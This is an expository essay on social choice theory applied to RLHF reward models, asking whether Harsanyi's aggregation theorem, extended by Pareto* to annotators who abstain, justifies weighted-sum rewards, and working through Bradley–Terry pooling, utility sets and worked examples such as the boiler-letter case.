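# Does respecting annotators who abstain justify a weighted-sum reward model?

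## How many annotators' comparisons become one reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each of an AI assistant's answers a numerical score. Developers train it on the judgments of annotators, who usually see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, so the scores largely determine whose preferences the assistant follows.

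Annotators sometimes have no preference to report. Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to a tenant who wants help writing to a landlord about a broken boiler. Reply A drafts a firm letter and reply B a conciliatory one. Thirty annotators prefer A, and the other seventy say they cannot judge between the two. The designer of the reward model has to decide whether A should score higher, and by how much. Ignoring the seventy would make A the unanimous winner, but scoring the replies equally would overrule the only annotators who had a preference.

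The economists Kurata and Nakamura (2026) begin *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* with a case that has the same structure, but is about two policies instead of two letters. They extend John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for ranking options by a weighted sum of people's utilities to such cases. Whether their argument applies to reward models depends partly on how annotators' comparisons produce a reward model, and partly on what a "utility" is.

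### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, and an annotator picks one. This adds a triple $(x, y_c, y_r)$ to the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard around the time of ChatGPT's release, used about 33,000 prompts for this step, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

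The next step turns the triples into scores, nearly always with the Bradley–Terry model. This model supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of an annotator choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and let $d$ stand for $i$'s lead over $j$ in score, the chance becomes the logistic function of that lead:

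$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

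$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected answer, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. Each triple therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, most strongly when the current scores rank the two in the wrong order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the most common objective for reward models.

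Last comes the optimisation of the language model. Developers adjust it to maximise

$$\text{average score of its answers} \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model},$$

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and $\beta$ sets how much drift the developers will accept. They need the penalty because the scores are only trustworthy near the kind of answers that annotators saw. Without it, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains, the language model finds degenerate answers that happen to score well.

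By 2026 this pipeline is one part of a much longer training process. Leading models go through many rounds of training, much of it on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no annotator has to compare answers. Developers still use preference-based scores; DeepSeek, for instance, returned to them in the final stage of training R1. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the triples, a method called direct preference optimisation. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, and Rawat points out that it raises the same question of whose preferences count.

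### Where the pooling happens

The triple $(x, y_c, y_r)$ doesn't record which annotator made the choice. Summing the loss over all triples combines the annotators' choices as if one slightly erratic person had made them all.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models this process formally. Each annotator has their own reward function, and each query goes to a randomly drawn annotator, who answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from their own rewards. If the reward model can assign any gap between the rewards of a single pair, A and B, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ equals the share of labels that favour A. If 70% of the labels favour A, the fitted gap is $\log(70/30)$, or about 0.85.

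This fitted lead generally differs from the average of the annotators' own leads. If half the annotators put A ahead by 3 and the other half put B ahead by 1, the average lead for A is 1, but the pooled labels favour A only 61% of the time and the fitted lead is 0.45. Rawat makes the general point that pooling estimates a score which summarises an aggregation rule, and that the rule depends on how developers sampled the annotators, what labels they allowed and which loss they chose. Pooling always involves some such rule, though a different one might have been better or worse.

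The triple has no slot for the seventy abstentions in the boiler case, so the simplest course is to drop them. That leaves thirty labels, all for A, and the dataset is identical to one from only thirty annotators who all preferred A. The loss then keeps falling however large A's lead becomes, and only practical limits on training (other pairs that share the same parameters, and the habit of passing over the data just once) stop the lead from growing. If the developers instead count each abstention as half a vote for each answer, A has 65% of the votes and leads by 0.62. The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with either choice, so the developers can't use it to decide between them.

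In practice the problem often doesn't arise because the form gives annotators no way to abstain. Human preference datasets seldom allow "neither", according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), since such a label seems to carry no useful information about the pair. Ties can be common where they are allowed. In a length-filtered version of MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs, about 26% of the annotations are ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) ignored them all in both training and evaluation. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used a form with buttons for A, B, a tie and "both bad / cannot judge", but only to audit finished models, not to train a reward model. The last button also doesn't distinguish annotators who think both responses are bad from those who cannot judge.

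Changing how the comparisons are pooled later requires knowing which annotator made each one, and public datasets vary widely in whether they record this. Anthropic's HH dataset came from about 115 annotators, but the release does not link them to the pairs they judged, as *MixDPO* (2026) notes. HelpSteer2 originally contained only the mean of five annotators' scores. A later update added the individual scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). PRISM has profiles of more than 1,500 annotators, but each conversation has a single annotator, so no two people judge the same item. Community Alignment focuses on differences of opinion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 people in five countries ranked its answers by their own values and interests, with instructions not to rely on any outside standard.

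Annotators often disagree, and combining their comparisons into one reward model can lose that disagreement. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers annotated each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found only 2,885 pairs (27.6%) on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers also agreed with each other.

### Lotteries and Harsanyi's theorem

A language model samples its answers, so it may respond to the tenant's request with the firm letter one time and the conciliatory one the next. Training therefore adjusts a probability distribution over answers. Economists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. In the training objective, the value of this lottery is its average score, which is also how economists have long valued lotteries.

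Their theory of it is expected utility theory. A person attaches a number $u(z)$, a utility, to each outcome $z$, and ranks a lottery $l$ by the sum $\sum_z l(z)u(z)$. This looks like a strong assumption about psychology, but it follows from axioms about preferences alone, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state four of them in plain words:

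- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. (Both may be, which is a tie.)
- Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- Independence: if $p$ is better than $q$, then mixing the same chance of some $r$ into both leaves the first mixture better.
- Continuity: if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ better than $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

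The numbers come from choices under risk. Suppose that besides the two letters there is an answer C, which is only a suggestion that the tenant search the web. Ann likes A best and C least, so we can set her utilities for them at 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, her utility for B is 0.6. The endpoints are arbitrary because multiplying all her utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, gives another scale that represents the same preferences.

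To combine the preferences of a group, we need an aggregator, meaning a rule or model that turns many people's preferences into a collective one. (The economics papers call the holder of the collective preference a "social planner".) In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that every person and the aggregator obey the axioms of expected utility, and that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the aggregator. It follows that the aggregator's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. Mongin (1994) counted this among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, understandably, since none of the premises involves addition.

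Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give the exact statement for complete preferences. The indifference condition holds if and only if

$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma$$

for some weights $\theta_i$ and constant $\gamma$, where $u_0$ belongs to the aggregator and $u_i$ to person $i$. Weights may be negative here, so the aggregator can count somebody's preference against an option. To exclude that one needs the condition usually known as Pareto: if everyone holds $p$ to be at least as good as $q$, so must the aggregator. Pareto holds if and only if the same formula holds with no negative weights.

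A small example shows what this rules out. Bob likes B best, with utility 1, and places A halfway between B and C. The last column gives the scores of an aggregator that ranks the three answers in the same order as Ann.

| Answer | Ann | Bob | Ann + Bob | 2 × Ann + Bob | A rival score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, firm letter | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B, conciliatory letter | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
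| C, "search the web" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival score breaks Pareto, even though it ranks C last, as Ann and Bob both do, and ranks A above B, as Ann does but Bob doesn't. The violation appears when the choice is between B for certain and a lottery with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C. Ann prefers B, by 0.6 to 0.55, and so does Bob, by 1 to 0.275, but the rival score puts the lottery ahead, by 0.55 to 0.5. The only way to write the rival score as a weighted sum gives Ann a weight of about 1.07 and Bob a weight of about −0.14. With A fixed at 1 and C at 0, Pareto requires a score for B between 0.6 and 2.

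The theorem gives no guidance inside that range. Equal weights put B first, but A comes first once Ann's weight exceeds 1.25 times Bob's. The weights also mean little until someone fixes the units, because doubling Ann's weight has the same effect as doubling her utility scale. A designer using Harsanyi's theorem still has to decide how to compare Ann's utilities with Bob's.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example about fruit to explain why the values are added. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting their fruit in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by Pareto the aggregator must be too. If two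 coconuts have a value of zero, half the value of pleasing both equals half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two values. Someone who cares about equality may well reject the aggregator's indifference, because the second toss always leaves just one person with a coconut. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept Pareto for certain outcomes and deny it for risky ones.

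In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) restates the theorem for artificial agents that serve several people and warns that it assumes everyone uses the same probabilities.

### People who cannot rank two answers

The seventy annotators in the boiler case seem to violate the first axiom, completeness. They do not hold A to be at least as good as B, and they do not hold B to be at least as good as A. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory for people like this. The version that later work on aggregation uses represents a person by a whole set of utility functions, the ones that the person finds plausible. Danan and colleagues credit it to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), who showed that a preference has this form exactly when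 it satisfies the usual axioms, with a slightly stronger continuity axiom and without completeness. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the utility set, the rule is

$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_z p(z)u(z) \ge \sum_z q(z)u(z) \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The person considers $p$ at least as good as $q$ only if $p$ has at least as much expected utility as $q$ under every utility function they find plausible. If there is only one such function, this reduces to ordinary expected utility.

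Carla has never had to write to a landlord. She can see the tenant's problem as Ann does or as Bob does, and she does not know which view is right. Her utility set therefore contains Ann's function, Bob's function and every blend of the two. She is sure that letters A and B are both better than C. She also prefers B for certain to the 55–45 lottery over A and C, since B has the higher utility under both Ann's function and Bob's. She cannot rank A against B, because Ann's function gives A 1 and B 0.6, while Bob's gives A 0.5 and B 1.

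Recording this as a tie would be a mistake. Economists call Carla's condition incomparability. A small change in the value of one option is enough to break a tie, but it usually doesn't resolve incomparability. Suppose we replace B with something slightly worse, a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C. Someone who was indifferent between A and B would now choose A. Carla still cannot choose, because A is better on Ann's numbers (1 against 0.54) and the new option is better on Bob's (0.9 against 0.5).

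Danan and colleagues give two reasons to allow for such preferences. People may be truly indecisive, as Carla is, or they may have complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified, in which case the utility set describes the observer's ignorance. An annotator could answer "cannot judge" in either case, but could also do so out of boredom, which utility sets do not describe.

If the seventy are like Carla, Pareto does not apply to the boiler letters, because it requires everyone to hold that one option is at least as good as the other, and the seventy do not. Still, none of the hundred annotators holds B to be at least as good as A, and Kurata and Nakamura propose that the aggregator should respect this weaker agreement too.

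There are three broad views of what to build. Supporters of weighted sums follow Harsanyi and use Kurata and Nakamura's theorem to extend his formula to people with sets of plausible utility functions, adding up one function from each person's set. Others would have a reward model keep several scores instead of one, so that it can represent disagreement or doubt. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* favours mixture and distributional reward models for this reason. A third group draws on voting theory, treats annotators' comparisons as ballots, and wants developers to choose the counting rule deliberately instead of accepting whichever one the Bradley–Terry loss produces.

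## The argument for weighted sums when some people withhold judgment

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person has one utility function, but Carla has many. Danan and colleagues showed what Pareto implies for people like her. Kurata and Nakamura then added a condition, Pareto\*, for cases where Pareto doesn't apply because somebody abstains. Together, the two results extend the weighted sum to groups in which nobody has complete preferences, provided the aggregator may also withhold judgment.

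### What Pareto implies for utility sets

A selection consists of one utility function from each person's utility set. Ann's set has one member, so every selection includes it. Carla's set contains Ann's function, Bob's function and every blend of the two, so a selection may include any one of these for Carla.

Danan and colleagues gave the aggregator a utility set too, $\mathcal{U}_0$. They proved that, under a technical condition, Pareto holds if and only if every function $u_0$ in that set has the form

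$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0,$$

for some selection $(u_1, \dots, u_n)$, some weights $\theta_i$ and some constant $\gamma$. Both the selection and the weights may change from one $u_0$ to the next. If everyone, including the aggregator, has just one utility function, this is Harsanyi's formula.

In a group of only Ann and Carla, any weighted sum of Ann's function and one of Carla's is, apart from its scale, a blend of Ann's function and Bob's. Pareto therefore limits the aggregator to such blends but leaves open how many it uses. An aggregator satisfies Pareto whether it uses all of these blends, only Ann's function, or only Bob's. In the first case it cannot rank the two letters, in the second it puts A first, and in the third it puts B first.

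The technical condition requires the set of all functions that some selection and some weights can produce to be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes where it isn't. Person 1's utilities are −1, 1, 0 and 0. Person 2 finds every function with utilities 1, $s$, $t$ and $-1-s-t$ plausible, as long as $s^2+t^2 \le 1$. The aggregator's utilities are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Pareto holds, yet no weighted sum equals the aggregator's function, although some come arbitrarily close. Weights of 9 and 10, with $t = 0.1$ and $s \approx -0.995$, give 1, −0.95, 1 and −1.05. Weights of 99 and 100 can give 1, −0.995, 1 and −1.005. Better approximations need ever larger weights.

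This cannot happen if a finite list of functions generates each person's utility set, as Ann's and Bob's functions generate Carla's set. It also cannot happen if people meet a minimal agreement condition, which for complete preferences means that there is at least one pair of lotteries in which everyone strictly prefers the same one.

A second example from Danan and colleagues matters more to a designer because it concerns how the weights can be interpreted. Person 1 has one utility function. Person 2 is unsure about outcome $x$ and finds two utility functions plausible, along with their blends. The aggregator also has two utility functions and their blends.

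| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2, if $x$ is good | Person 2, if $x$ is bad | Aggregator, first function | Aggregator, second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| $y$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $z$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $w$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aggregator's first function gives person 1 a weight of ¾ and gives a weight of ¼ to person 2's function on which $x$ is good. The second gives person 1 a weight of ¼ and gives a weight of ¾ to person 2's function on which $x$ is bad. No other weights produce these numbers. The aggregator satisfies Pareto, but we can't describe it by fixing each person's weight first and then choosing which of their utility functions to use, because person 1's weight depends on which of person 2's functions is used.

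In *Aggregating sets of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities* (2013), the same economists had found a condition that does separate weights from utilities by restricting how the aggregator's ranking may change when people's preferences change. The condition also forces the aggregator to use every selection, and in 2015 they left open whether a weaker one would be enough.

### Where Pareto has no force

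If even one person abstains on a pair, as Carla does, Pareto doesn't constrain how that pair is ranked, however many other people have a preference. With ninety-nine Anns and one Carla, an aggregator could give all the weight to Carla and select Bob's function from her set. It would then rank B above A and still satisfy Pareto, even though ninety-nine people prefer A and nobody prefers B.

Kurata and Nakamura exclude this with Pareto\*. In symbols, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$,

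$$\text{if } p \not\succsim_i q \text{ for every person } i, \text{ then } p \not\succsim_0 q,$$

where the subscript 0 stands for the aggregator. Nobody in the group holds B to be at least as good as A, so the aggregator may not hold that either. It may still prefer A, or it may abstain, but it may not prefer B and it may not treat the letters as equally good.

If everyone has complete preferences, then failing to hold $p$ at least as good as $q$ is the same as strictly preferring $q$. Pareto\* then only requires a complete aggregator to follow a unanimous strict preference, which hardly anyone would dispute. The controversial part is the extension to people who abstain. Carla counts as agreeing that B is not at least as good as A only because she has no view, and one Ann with ninety-nine Carlas rules out a tie just as a hundred Anns would. But Pareto\* requires little of the aggregator,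 which can always comply by abstaining on the pair.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if the group has a no-conflict pair, Pareto\* holds if and only if for every selection $(u_1, \dots, u_n)$ the aggregator's utility set contains some

$$u_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i + \beta,$$

where no weight $\alpha_i$ is negative and at least one is positive. A no-conflict pair consists of two outcomes that every plausible utility function of every person ranks strictly the same way. In the boiler case A and C are such a pair, since every function of Ann's, Bob's and Carla's puts the firm letter above the suggestion to search the web.

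Suppose the thirty annotators who prefer A are all like Ann and the seventy who abstain are all like Carla. A selection then assigns each of the seventy some blend of Ann's function and Bob's. With a weight of 1 for everybody, three of the possible selections give these totals:

| How the seventy see the letters | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as Ann does | 100 | 60 | 0 |
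| Half as Ann does, half as Bob does | 82.5 | 74 | 0 |
| All as Bob does | 65 | 88 | 0 |

An aggregator whose utility set consists of all such totals satisfies both Pareto and Pareto\*. It ranks both A and B above C. Like the seventy, it abstains between A and B, because some of the totals favour A and others favour B.

The aggregator prefers A outright if each of the thirty instead has a weight of 3. A then leads by 125 to 124 even when all seventy see the letters as Bob does, and by more in every other selection. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and neither did Harsanyi's original, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* before adding further axioms that do.

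The theorem requires a weighted sum for each selection, but the weights may also differ from one selection to another, and some may be zero. An aggregator that uses only Ann's function therefore passes the test in the boiler case, since for any selection it can put all the weight on one of the thirty. Kurata and Nakamura correctly describe their rules as forbidding the planner to ignore any combination of utility functions, but the rules do allow the planner to ignore a person within a combination.

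The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The set of outcomes is finite. Answers of limited length in a fixed vocabulary satisfy this. Other tasks may not: *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), which proves an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem for systems that learn from several reward functions, notes that the possible courses of events may be uncountably many. Harsanyi's theorem can fail there if the unanimity condition covers only some of the probability distributions over them.
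- People have preferences over lotteries, not just over single outcomes, and these satisfy every axiom of expected utility except completeness.
- Utility sets are convex and compact, and contain no constant functions. Convexity means that a blend of two plausible functions is also plausible. This costs nothing, because adding the blends changes no preference. Compactness means that the set is bounded and contains its limits. Since some blend of a function and its exact reverse is constant, nobody in the model finds both a ranking and its reverse plausible.
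- There is a no-conflict pair. Suppose instead that the group consists of Ann and someone whose utilities are exactly the negative of hers. The two never agree that one lottery is not at least as good as another, so Pareto\* permits any aggregator at all, including many whose functions are not weighted sums of theirs. For AI answers the assumption looks safe, because a page of gibberish can nearly always serve as the worse outcome.
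- The aggregator may have a utility set too, and so may abstain. A single score is the special case of a set with one member, which then has to serve for every selection.

In Kurata and Nakamura's setting, the result for Pareto does not need closedness as a separate condition, because the other assumptions imply it. If the utility sets are compact and a no-conflict pair exists, then no blend of people's functions is constant, which implies that the set of all their weighted sums is closed.

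### Why the theorem holds

One direction takes only a few lines. Write $u(p)$ for the expected utility of lottery $p$ under the function $u$. Suppose the aggregator's set contains a weighted sum for every selection, and suppose that nobody holds $p$ to be at least as good as $q$. Then each person $i$ has at least one plausible function $u_i$ with $u_i(q) > u_i(p)$. For someone who prefers $q$ this is obvious, and for someone who abstains it is part of what abstaining means. Put these functions together and they form a selection, so the aggregator's set contains a function $u_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i + \beta$. For this function,

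$$u_0(q) - u_0(p) = \sum_i \alpha_i \big(u_i(q) - u_i(p)\big) > 0,$$

because every bracket is positive, no weight is negative and at least one weight is positive. The aggregator thus finds plausible a function that favours $q$, and so it does not hold $p$ to be at least as good as $q$. That is exactly what Pareto\* requires.

For the other direction, Kurata and Nakamura suppose that some selection has no weighted sum in the aggregator's set, and construct two lotteries on which the aggregator violates Pareto\*.

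With three answers, we can draw the construction in two dimensions. We set every function's utility for C to 0 and plot its utilities for A and B as a point. Ann's function is at (1, 0.6) and Bob's is at (0.5, 1). Their weighted sums fill a wedge from the origin whose two edges pass through Ann's point and Bob's point. The positive multiples of the aggregator's functions form a second wedge. If the aggregator's set contains no weighted sum of Ann's function and Bob's, the two wedges touch only at the origin, and a line through the origin can separate them.

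With more answers the wedges become convex cones and the line becomes a hyperplane, which we can describe by a list of coefficients $\lambda(z)$, one for each outcome. Using a theorem on convex cones that V. L. Klee published in 1955, Kurata and Nakamura obtain coefficients for which

$$\sum_z \lambda(z)u_i(z) > 0 \ge \sum_z \lambda(z)u_0(z)$$

for every function $u_i$ in the selection and every function $u_0$ of the aggregator. The first inequality has to be strict, because Pareto\* applies only when everyone has a function that strictly favours the same lottery. The no-conflict pair makes this possible. Without it, the selection's cone could contain a function together with its negative, and no coefficients can give both of those a positive sum.

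The coefficients do not yet form a lottery, since some may be negative and they need not add up to 1. Kurata and Nakamura first shift each utility function by a constant so that its values add up to zero. Adding the same number to every coefficient then changes none of the sums. They add enough to make every coefficient positive and divide by the total, which gives a lottery $p$. The second lottery, $q$, gives every outcome the same chance. Expected utility is strictly higher for $p$ than for $q$ under each function in the selection, and at least as high for $q$ as for $p$ under each of the aggregator's functions. So $q$ is at least as good as $p$ according to the aggregator but not according to any individual, and Pareto\* fails.

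We can apply the recipe to the rival score from the earlier example, which gives 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0 to C. Its point (1, 0.5) lies just outside the wedge between Ann and Bob. The line on which B's utility is 0.55 times A's separates the point from the wedge, and its coefficients for A, B and C are −0.55, 1 and −0.45. Adding 1.55 to each and dividing by the total of 4.65 gives a lottery with chances of about 21.5%, 54.8% and 23.7%. Ann values this lottery at 0.544 and an even three-way chance at 0.533. Bob values them at 0.656 and 0.5. The rival score ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.489 and 0.5. Subtracting the probabilities in the 55–45 lottery over A and C from those of getting B for certain also gives the original coefficients. That was the choice that revealed the problem with the rival score earlier.

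### Functions the aggregator may not leave out

Under Pareto, every function in the aggregator's set comes from some selection. Under Pareto\*, every selection has a function in the aggregator's set. The aggregator ranks a pair only when all its functions agree, so adding a function can only reduce the number of pairs it ranks. Pareto limits which functions the aggregator may add, so it must rank any pair that everyone in the group ranks the same way. Pareto\* limits which functions it may leave out, so it can't rank a pair that everyone in the group leaves unranked.

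Suppose a group consists of a hundred Carlas, none of whom can rank the two letters. Under Pareto alone, the aggregator may still adopt Ann's utility function and prefer the firm letter. Danan and colleagues state that a collective preference can be complete even when every individual's is incomplete. Kurata and Nakamura consider this a loss compared with Harsanyi's theorem. When everybody has the same single utility function, Harsanyi's aggregator must adopt it, and one would expect the same when everybody has the same set of utility functions.

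Their Corollary 1 recovers this property in two steps. First, Pareto\* implies that if everyone finds a function $u$ plausible, so does the aggregator, up to a change of scale, because one possible selection takes $u$ from every person, and any weighted sum of copies of $u$ is a multiple of $u$. Second, if everyone has the same utility set, Pareto and Pareto\* together imply that the aggregator has that set too. The first step puts every shared function in the aggregator's set, and Pareto excludes all others. So if a hundred people are all like Carla, the aggregator must have her doubts too. If someone like Ann replaces one of them, the aggregator may prefer the firm letter but doesn't have to.

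### Weaker kinds of agreement

Someone who thinks Pareto\* demands too much might fall back on a condition called Non-Reversal. It requires only that if everyone strictly prefers $p$ to $q$, the aggregator may not hold $q$ to be at least as good as $p$. Kurata and Nakamura prove that this holds if and only if at least one function of the aggregator is a weighted sum of at least one selection. (The proof uses utility sets in which every function reflects every strict preference, which they show they can assume without loss of generality.)

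This leaves the aggregator a lot of freedom. Its plausible functions could include both Ann's and one that ranks "search the web" above every other answer. The aggregator would then not rank the firm letter against the web search, even though everyone in the group prefers the letter. So avoiding outright reversals is not enough to connect the aggregator closely to the people it represents.

Another fallback is to respect abstention only when it is unanimous. Kurata and Nakamura call this Pareto Incomparability: if nobody can compare $p$ and $q$, neither can the aggregator. It follows from Pareto\*, but on its own it lets in negative weights. Their Proposition 2 takes two plausible functions from each person, $u_i$ and $v_i$, such that no nonnegative weighted sum of the $u_i$ equals one of the $v_i$, even after adding constants. The aggregator's set must then contain a function of the form

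$$u_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i - \sum_i \alpha'_i v_i + \beta,$$

with nonnegative $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha'_i$ that are not all zero. The implication runs one way only. An aggregator may have all these functions and still violate Pareto Incomparability.

The minus sign is possible because incomparability is symmetric, so a condition that mentions only incomparability doesn't rule out an aggregator that reverses everyone's preferences. For example, an aggregator could take the hundred Carlas' utility set and reverse the sign of every function in it. It would prefer C to both letters, which is the opposite of what everyone wants, but it would still satisfy Pareto Incomparability because it would fail to compare exactly the pairs that the Carlas fail to compare.

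Danan and colleagues show that Harsanyi's indifference condition, applied to utility sets, also yields two functions per person, one counted in favour and one against. For the two people in the table of four outcomes, the condition allows any aggregator, because they are never both indifferent between two different lotteries. One permitted function adds person 1's utilities to twice person 2's if $x$ is good, and subtracts person 2's if $x$ is bad. Its values for the four outcomes are 4, 1, 1 and 0. No sum with a single function and a single weight for each person can reproduce them, even if weights may be negative.

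Pareto Incomparability would not help with the boiler letters anyway, because thirty of the hundred annotators can compare them. Pareto\* is the condition that connects the thirty preferences with the seventy abstentions.

### Versions with fewer axioms

The assumptions about finite outcomes and continuous preferences are less essential than they look. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, keep only transitivity and a strong form of independence. In one of their examples, a woman values money but finds fame infinitely more valuable. No ordinary utility function represents her preferences, because no finite amount of money makes up for even the smallest loss of fame. They replace each person's single utility number with a vector, such as a list of numbers in which the last entry only breaks ties. Vectors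 also allow for incomparability, because some rank neither above nor below each other. With finitely many people, the aggregator's preference is still a sum of the individual utilities. With infinitely many, a linear rule replaces the sum but still adds the utilities of any finite subgroup.

McCarthy and colleagues derive this from four conditions. Two are Pareto and its counterpart for indifference. Under the third, strong Pareto, the aggregator strictly prefers $p$ to $q$ if everyone holds $p$ to be at least as good as $q$ and somebody strictly prefers it. The fourth concerns a person who abstains. Given Pareto and a rich enough range of options, the fourth condition follows from the simple principle that if one person cannot compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the aggregator cannot compare them either. Pareto\* doesn't cover that case, because people who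 are indifferent hold each option to be at least as good as the other.

Strong Pareto also rules out zero weights. Ann is indifferent between B for certain and a 60–40 lottery over A and C, so the aggregator that uses only her function is indifferent too. Carla prefers B for certain, since it does at least as well as the lottery under every function in her set and strictly better under all but Ann's. Strong Pareto therefore requires the aggregator to prefer B for certain, which rules out using only Ann's function. A supporter of weighted sums who wants the seventy to count should thus add strong Pareto to Pareto\*.

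The good results do not hold for uncertain beliefs. In the companion paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), the aggregator must ignore some people's tastes under Pareto\*, even if everyone has the same beliefs.

### Harsanyi's theorem in machine learning

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that alignment researchers who argue for serving people's aggregate preferences usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem, and it cites work by Critch and Russell (2017) and Demski (2018). It objects that the theorem needs a way to compare utilities between people and a utility function for each person, which people who face incomparable options may not have.

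Utility sets answer the first part of this objection rather well. With incomplete preferences, the single weighted sum becomes a set of weighted sums, and some of the group's indecision carries over to the aggregate. The second part of the objection remains, because none of these theorems determines the weights.

Pitis uses Harsanyi's theorem to combine reward functions, which may represent several people or one person's competing goals. Pitis assumes only the condition for indifference in order to allow negative weights. If everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, a designer may want the combined reward to oppose whatever the sociopath wants.

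The main result concerns goals that discount the future at different rates. In the leading example, an agent chooses every day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 today, and each day of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3 today and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Adding the two values gives 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 1.00 for playing forever. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and postpones work again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

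Pitis proves that no fixed weights avoid this problem in general. The solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened, by multiplying each goal's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights of play and work go from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.9. If all the goals discount the future equally, the weights can stay fixed, and Pitis concludes that the theorem then justifies the ordinary weighted sum. A reward model that gives one score to one finished answer need not have this problem, because it does not have to weigh one day against another.

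*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) applies the argument more directly to reward models. It cites Harsanyi to justify targeting the average of all users' utilities, and shows that a score fitted to pooled labels can rank two answers in the wrong order, not just misstate the size of the lead. Suppose 70% of users give an answer a utility of 1, the other 30% give it −3, and everyone gives the alternative 0. The answer's average utility is −0.2, so the alternative should win. But when users choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the answer gets about 53% of the pooled labels. The fitted score therefore puts it ahead, because the loss in effect discounts people with strong preferences.

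Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss, which depends only on which answer has the higher score, not on the size of the gap. It recovers the ranking by average utility if users' deviations from the average are symmetric. They are not symmetric in the example of the 70% and the 30%. In a simulation with language-model personas based on real people, the loss reduced disagreement with the average ranking from 12% to 8% of pairs.

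Their users always choose one of the two answers, and each has a single utility function. If some had utility sets instead, Harsanyi's theorem would no longer give a single average to aim for. With equal weights, the target would become a set of averages, one for each selection of a utility function from every user's set. For a pair like the two boiler letters, some of those averages can be higher for one answer and some for the other.

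## The argument for several scores and a "cannot compare" answer

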